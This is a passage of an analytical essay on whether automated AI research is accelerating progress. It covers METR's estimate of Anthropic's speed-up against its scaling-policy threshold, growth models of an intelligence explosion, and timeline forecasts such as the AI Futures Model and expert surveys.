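Whether the factor is slightly below or above 2 matters because Anthropic has written that number into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra gives the two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
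2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In a filing for its share offering in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks the company already has.

The policy's wording is open to interpretation. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. On the other hand, the first condition is met if Anthropic merely expects a doubling, and the word "plausibly" sets a low standard for the second. If the rule requires AI alone to double the pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup,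 the total acceleration must reach 2.25, which is above METR's main estimate but well within its interval.

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August risk report. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used one of the indicators in the private report to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

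In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had already reached a similarly divided verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that a substantial speed-up could come well before full automation, the situation the July threshold describes.

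The review of the July models appeared almost four months after the date it covers. A company progressing twice as fast as before would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

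## Whether automated research would feed on itself

A laboratory that has doubled its pace of research with AI's help might stay at that pace, slow down, or keep accelerating because each better model helps to build the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the last possibility in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

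Aschenbrenner opens his second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, with Good's argument and then explains why he expected a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He thought AI companies would have tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers day and night, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory. He thought a million times as much effort should make research at least ten times as fast, though not a million times. The result would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from AGI.

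The idea now has support from inside the industry. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), co-written by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others, argues from preliminary evidence that the feedback loop could radically accelerate progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It argues that better machines will also face harder problems, because the easy improvements are made first, so progress will speed up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

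### A growth model

Economists describe this contest with an equation adapted from the work of Charles Jones in the 1990s:

growth rate of S = L^a × S^(−b)

S is the level of software, meaning how much a given amount of computation achieves. L is research labour, a measures how strongly the pace responds to more labour, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time S doubles, so a company must keep hiring to maintain its pace.

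Automation makes L proportional to S, because when the researchers are copies of a program, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), and it rises over time only if a/b exceeds 1.

If b = 1 and a = 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would together take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If the first took a month, software would become infinitely good in under eight months. That can't happen, so the equation must fail before then, but it could hold for long enough to matter.

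With a = 0.7, progress never stops, but it keeps slowing down. Each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before, so the eleventh takes eight times as long as the first.

A feedback loop that slows down can still produce dramatic progress if it starts fast enough. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms double in efficiency every 7.2 months. If automation made progress ten times as fast at the start, the first doubling would take 22 days.

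| a (with b = 1) | Progress in the first year | Time to gain five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | five orders after five months, then more | 5 months |
| 1.0 | 5 orders | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 2.3 orders | 8 years |

Even in the last row, the first year brings more than four years of progress at the old rate. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the size of the one-time boost would probably overcome diminishing returns for a good number of orders of magnitude. His prediction of a decade of progress in a year could hold even if a/b doesn't exceed 1, but a much lower ratio would require a larger initial boost.

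(Published models usually keep a at or below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and they reach a high ratio through a low b. The ratio determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference between a and b determines how quickly.)

### What the ratio has been

Researchers can estimate the ratio a/b from past growth rates. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that a/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A ratio above 1 means that each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of efficiency.

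Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has contributed most to the case that automated research would feed on itself. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth estimated that software in several fields had improved 1 to 4 times as fast as research inputs had grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2 for this ratio. Epoch AI's writers have been more doubtful, although their estimates overlap with his. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues found a ratio of 0.83 for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives figures for language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, collects these results and adds a newer one.

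| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

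Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The inputs are also weaker than the table suggests. Tadepalli divides 0.92, the natural logarithm of a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, by 0.86, the logarithm of a 2.4-fold yearly growth in staff. Using the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found across 179 models raises the ratio to 2.1, while using Patel and Han's 44-fold gain over six years in small models lowers it to 0.7. Those two studies measured how efficiently models are trained, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently it can run them. No one has a measurement good enough to determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

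Research effort is just as hard to measure. For the figures in the table, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy. This misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. Including it would therefore lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the ratio.

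Ho and Whitfill get a lower ratio in a second calculation, which counts compute as well as staff. They take OpenAI's spending on compute to have grown 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, and give compute two-thirds of the weight. On those figures, research effort grew 3.2-fold a year while algorithms improved about threefold, for a ratio of 0.96.

They also doubt that the equation is reliable enough for this use. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would raise research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, which has no historical precedent. The model also counts researchers without accounting for their ability, but even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would be of little use.

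### Experiments need chips

When software improves, a company gets more AI researchers but no more chips. A million times as many researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Aschenbrenner thinks this shortage of chips is probably the most important bottleneck. He reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why, if extra research effort matters so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. One plausible answer is that the academics lack chips.

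Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would waste much less compute. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. A senior researcher can often predict the result of an intern's proposed experiment, and an AI that had studied every experiment the company ever ran might predict far more results. Many ideas also need little compute to test. For example, researchers trained the original transformer on eight chips in a few days.

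How far labour can substitute for chips depends on how the two combine. The table shows how much faster research would go with a million times as much labour and the same number of chips. It uses the CES function from Kwa's estimate of researchers' uplift, with labour and experiment compute as the inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Equal weights | Compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|
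| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 0.83 | 24 times | 6.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration is modest under Cobb-Douglas, where the elasticity is 1, and impossible with an elasticity of 0.5. Most of the drop in the possible speed-up comes as the elasticity falls from 1 to 0.83, a difference that economists would struggle to detect even in good data. In Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an elasticity of 0.83 means that even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That is far below a millionfold speed-up, but it would be more than enough to fit a decade of progress into a year.

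For a loop that sustains itself, any ceiling is fatal in the end. Once extra labour stops adding to research effort, ideas go on getting harder and growth slows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions with chips held fixed. In the notation used here:

- If labour and compute are good substitutes (elasticity above 1), an explosion requires a/b > 1, as before.
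- Under Cobb-Douglas, it requires (weight of labour) × a/b > 1.
- If they are poor substitutes (elasticity below 1), it requires b to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers alone would then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. A Cobb-Douglas production function then gives labour a weight of one-third, which lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

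Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If a company responds by spending much more of its budget on chips, the two are probably good substitutes. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58.

But models also grew, and experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to researchers' salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers were of little use without big experiments. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra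 labour is worthless without extra experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not matter. But if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it depends on the number of near-frontier experiments having stayed constant for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that outsiders know little about the split.

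A better reply to the objection than an appeal to clever researchers is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Aschenbrenner observes that every tenfold gain in training efficiency gives a company ten times as much effective compute for experiments. If so, labour and experiments both grow in proportion to S, and the condition for an explosion returns to a/b > 1 even if neither input can replace the other.

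This reply fails if only experiments near the frontier are informative. Better algorithms let a company do more with its research chips, but they also raise the effective compute of its best model by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run doesn't change. The disagreement is therefore about whether results from small models hold for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past gains grew with scale, which suggests that small experiments can mislead, though their own models were tiny. Ho and Whitfill propose two direct tests, which are to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and to try at large scale what worked at small scale. They concede that the second test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

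All of this takes the number of chips as given. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues dropped that assumption in a 2026 model, which Cunningham and colleagues build on. In the model, companies earn more money from better AI and spend it on chips and data, which improve the AI further. The strength of these revenue loops adds to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the revenue loops added 0.4, the total of 1.1 would sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The revenue loops are slower, because companies must earn the money and then wait for the chips.

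### Training runs take time

Even with unlimited labour and chips, progress would take time, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The growth equation does not include these delays. As Ho and Whitfill point out, it allows software to become infinitely good almost at once if the number of researchers rises fast enough.

In the example with a = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, software is about a thousand times as efficient after six months, and the next doubling takes a week. A frontier training run can take months, so no new model could be trained between one doubling and the next. If each doubling had to take at least three months, software would improve by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, a little over twice Aschenbrenner's historical rate. If the minimum were two weeks, it would improve by almost eight orders of magnitude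 a year.

Which minimum applies depends on how much progress needs a new large training run. A company can shorten a run from 90 days to 9 on the same chips, which cuts training compute tenfold but is worthwhile if algorithms improve by more than that during the longer run. Aschenbrenner also expects large gains from changes to existing models that need less compute, such as better reinforcement learning. Reasoning models arrived a few months after he wrote, which supports this view. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested a version of the growth equation in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in effort can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill warn that it would be even harder to fit to data.

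Waiting time therefore rules out the steepest part of the curve. It does not obviously rule out a decade of progress in a year.

### The last tasks left to people

The argument so far assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it at their old speed, that part limits the overall pace, just as the remaining work does when AI speeds up only the coding. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Economists have a similar result, named after William Baumol, in which the activities that don't improve come to make up most of the total cost.

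The limit is much looser if extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for the tasks left to people. Tadepalli derives that, with a fixed human staff and unlimited AI labour, research can grow by at most a factor of h^(−1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that people must do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution (σ = 0) | Tadepalli's central value (σ = 0.61) |
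|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 times | 22 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Any fixed share above zero eventually ends the acceleration, so an explosion requires the share to keep shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, AI must take over more tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Its efficiency at the tasks it already does must also rise fast enough that a company isn't spreading the same AI labour over more and more work. The estimate of 1.07 in the earlier table concerns efficiency.

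To measure how fast AI takes over tasks, he uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and he uses 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software, he gets a ratio of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), where anything above 1 is enough.

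Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the evidence, which is poor. He trusts more the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

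His optimism about the tasks left to people deserves less confidence. Task length is a poor guide to which tasks AI will do last. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the METR tasks close to its horizon, and those tasks are cleaner than real research. A good researcher may need only an afternoon to decide which experiment is worth a month of computing. If a few such decisions can't be automated, the human share of the work stops shrinking however long the horizon gets.

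Aschenbrenner partly accepted the objection. He thought the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, and guessed that this would delay the tenfold acceleration by a couple of years, to 2028.

A delay may matter less than it seems, because research can speed up enormously before the last task is automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, assumes that AI never automates everything and that no task can replace another. In most of its simulations, research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Chips and staff keep growing in this model, and its assumptions rule out accelerating growth unless those inputs grow ever faster. The model is therefore not evidence for an explosion, but it shows that progress can be very fast without one.

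### How far software can improve

Some software has a clear limit on how much it can be improved. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems of this sort, where a program can check the answer, and they think this will likely produce a series of growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient, and people would have to improve the other process for further progress. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program may be a spurt of this kind.

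The ceiling for algorithms as a whole is unknown. Aschenbrenner argues that a field that gained five orders of magnitude in the last decade should have at least another five to find, since today's methods are still crude. He adds that comparisons with biology make far more efficient learning plausible. Past gains are only weak evidence of future ones, because a nearly exhausted field also has a long record of success. But a ceiling would only limit how far an explosion goes and wouldn't prevent it from starting. With a = 1.2 and five orders of magnitude left, the loop would take seven times as long as the first doubling to use them all up.

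A less visible ceiling could come from scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this formula, C is a model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, they do nothing until the company trains with more compute, so even a large number of automated researchers would soon stop making progress if they had a fixed number of chips. The real relationship is surely less rigid. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used modest training compute, which suggests that better algorithms were still improving models without much more compute, at least at one company.

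The loop might also improve some abilities more than others. It continues only if AI gets better at optimising AI, and that skill may have little to do with running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with software and mathematics advancing much faster than messier work. They also think a narrow system might discover something general, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

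### How strong the loop is now

Most of these models ask what would happen after AI takes over research entirely. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people do part of the work. For that, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

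The return to research is again the ratio a/b. They set it at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds around 6.5 points. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, which means a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive.

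Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If the uplift AI gave researchers rose between the two releases from none to the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Even with the fourfold figure, which is probably too high, the gain per point is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, however, and it probably has. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's findings that each point had recently been adding more uplift than before. Anthropic's informal polls in October put the uplift at 12, three times the figure from March. If the company's models improved at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, they gained about eight points in those seven months, and each point added about 14%, which is almost at the threshold.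 But if the models improved twice as fast as the trend, they gained about 16 points, and each added only 7%.

Both figures are too high, because they treat a rise in researchers' output as an equal rise in research effort. If chips count for half of that effort, 14% also becomes 7%. The assumed return to research is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort has been growing much faster than it was when researchers estimated the return. Cunningham and colleagues could not find public figures for what any company spends on running AI for its own research.

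## How forecasters arrive at dates

A growth equation describes how fast AI would improve once it does the research. To predict when that will start, a forecaster also has to judge how far current models are from an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, and how quickly they are closing the gap. Some forecasters build these judgements into a simulation. Others state a probability directly or collect the opinions of people in the field.

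### The model behind "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025 together with a model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success. It started at 15 minutes and doubled the horizon until it reached a length the forecaster considered sufficient. It then added a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortened the total time to account for AI speeding up its own development. Many runs with randomly drawn settings produced a spread of dates.

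A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code in mid-2025 and concluded that its structure was at fault, more than any particular number in it. The main objection was to the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to an exponential curve and another 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An agent that could manage only one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could already work for a week, so evidence about what agents can do now hardly affects the forecast.

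METR's data were not enough to determine which curve was right. Two curves drawn by titotal, each with three parameters, fitted the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. The forecasters also disagreed about how long a horizon AI had to reach. Lifland required ten years and a fellow forecaster required a month and a half, a difference of more than six doublings.

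Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, accepted some of its points and promised changes to the write-up, but he disagreed about method. His position has some merit, because anyone who gives a date has to assume some curve, and writing the assumption down at least lets others challenge it.

The group later found a mistake in a curve it had shared on a graph. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, by February 2026 the 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the real model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve. The first figure doesn't favor the model over METR's plain exponential, which had also held up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a curve completes three doublings only about a tenth sooner than an exponential starting at the same pace, so a year of data could not separate the two.

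### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and simulates the whole path from today's coding agents to superintelligence. It works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster sets the amount of effective compute that an automated coder will need. In the original version this came from time horizons: how long a horizon the coder needs, how fast the horizon doubles now, and whether later doublings get easier.
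2. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a rising share of coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105%, not 100%, so that AI can do all coding at some finite level of ability.
3. Coding labour, from people and AI together, combines with compute for experiments to produce research. Each can partly replace the other, with an elasticity of about 0.87 in the median case.
4. AI's research taste improves as well, so the company learns more from the same experiments. Once coding is fully automated, taste becomes the main source of further acceleration.
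5. Research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

Since August 2026 the simulation has also included the training run a company needs to turn better algorithms into a better model. This addition lowers the simulated chance of a very fast takeoff.

The first step still uses the curve that titotal criticised, in the form of a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The table shows how, using a simplified calculation. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026, assumes that the next doubling takes four months, and gives the date at which the horizon reaches one or three working years of 2,000 hours each.

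| Each doubling takes | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | April 2032 | October 2033 |
| The same time | October 2029 | April 2030 |
| 10% less | May 2028 | July 2028 |

Tripling the threshold delays the date by two to eighteen months, while changing the curve moves it by four or five years. The range of dates extends much later in the full model, because doublings depend on effective compute and the supply of chips and staff grows more slowly after the 2020s. When one reader of the December version set the factor so that all doublings were equally difficult, the forecast date for the automated coder was 2042.

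### A model with eight parameters

Kwa did not think anyone could define time horizons well enough to pin that number down, so he built a smaller model without them. It keeps the growth equation for software but counts the people differently:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the human research staff, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, the staff can give each remaining one four times as much attention. The exponents α and ζ say how much extra labour and compute help, and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. A further equation ties automation to capability:

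f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent v measures how readily capability turns into automation. Kwa guessed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. A calculation using the middle of his ranges, without any simulation, gives almost the same date. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026. To reach 99%, f/(1 − f) has to grow 165-fold, which takes about 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute if v is 0.35. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, software improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, which together add 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. If that pace held steady, AI would reach 99% in the autumn of 2031. In a typical run, then, the help from automation roughly offsets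 the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the slower growth of chips and staff, so the date depends mostly on the current pace and on v.

Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. His own model gives a later date only if automation is very slow and returns diminish steeply. This result is useful because he left out the accelerating horizons and superhuman taste that produce the AI Futures Model's early dates. But he calls his inputs educated guesses, and he can't test the model on the past because AI automated very little research before 2025. He also assumes that every gain in effective compute automates some of the remaining research. Someone who thinks AI will stay bad at choosing experiments would reject that assumption, and the model provides no evidence for it.

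### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow each change. In April 2025 its members thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. By the start of 2026 they had moved their dates later, because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers and some benchmark scores were lower than they had expected. "AI 2027" predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Across everything Lifland and Kokotajlo could measure, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

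Then the dates came forward again. These are medians for the automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its task set, and new models had kept to the fast trend. The two forecasters cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change differs in kind from the others, because the required horizon is supposed to describe the job. A strong new model doesn't make the job easier, though it may show that a shorter horizon is enough.

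By August the group itself saw "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the finish line, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. They prefer uplift. The simplest version assumes that the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

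months to automated coder = d × log₂[(U_coder − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time d of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Reaching that level would take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. A present uplift of 1.5 would move the date to October 2028, and one of 4 would move it to September 2027. No input here can shift the date by two decades, which is an improvement over the time-horizon method.

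The doubling time is the weak point. It relies on surveys in which the coding uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The group argues that staff who always exaggerate would still report the right growth rate. That holds if they exaggerate the excess by a constant factor. But if they overstate their whole speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the reported 1.25 was really 0.83. AI was then slowing them down, so the formula has no positive excess to start from.

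All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but at least some members remained extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both ranges assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

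The group published new forecasts within a week and warned that there might be errors in them. All of the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development substantially. They gave between 35% and 65% to TED-AI, the AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the superhuman researcher at 50% before 2029. They reached the new date by several routes:

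| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
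| Staff reports of uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Most of the methods extend a few months of data from one company, Anthropic, and several depend on what its employees say about their own productivity or on ratings that its models produced. If Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary spurt, most of the dates will be too early. But most of the trend lines leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates may be too late if the feedback loop is strengthening. Davidson's model is an exception to both points because it assumes that a self-sustaining loop exists and estimates how long superintelligence would then take.

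The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the most suspicion. To get it, the group kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and those simulations are unusual. In the median one, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

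Filtering also treats METR's rough estimate as certain. Suppose the report was ten times as likely to appear if the 1.7 was real as if it wasn't. A forecaster who had given 4% to an acceleration of that size should then move to about 29%, because 0.04 × 10 / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 0.29. The forecaster could fairly reply that the model was wrong to give 4%, but then the runs kept by filtering also come from a faulty model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion.

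### Asking the researchers

Surveys avoid these problems because they use no model. An older one, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that the median expert expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2023 survey of AI researchers seems to support this, with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the same survey had given 2060 a year earlier. Over that year, its date for the full automation of labour also moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

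Sarma and colleagues add that wording can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The organisers asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance, and others for its probability by a given year. Someone with a settled forecast would give matching answers to both questions, but someone without one is likely to pick a moderate number either way. A modest probability for twenty years from now implies a later median than a moderate number of years does.

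The date a survey produces also depends on how the analyst processes the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to draw a full curve through each person's pairs and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the mean is 41% and the median is 20%. Both are legitimate summaries, but the mean makes the milestone sound about twice as likely.

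Publishing research on AI also doesn't seem to make people good at forecasting it. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers with papers at leading conferences forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

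METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a smaller study, addressed automated research more directly. In 2025, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. METR defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

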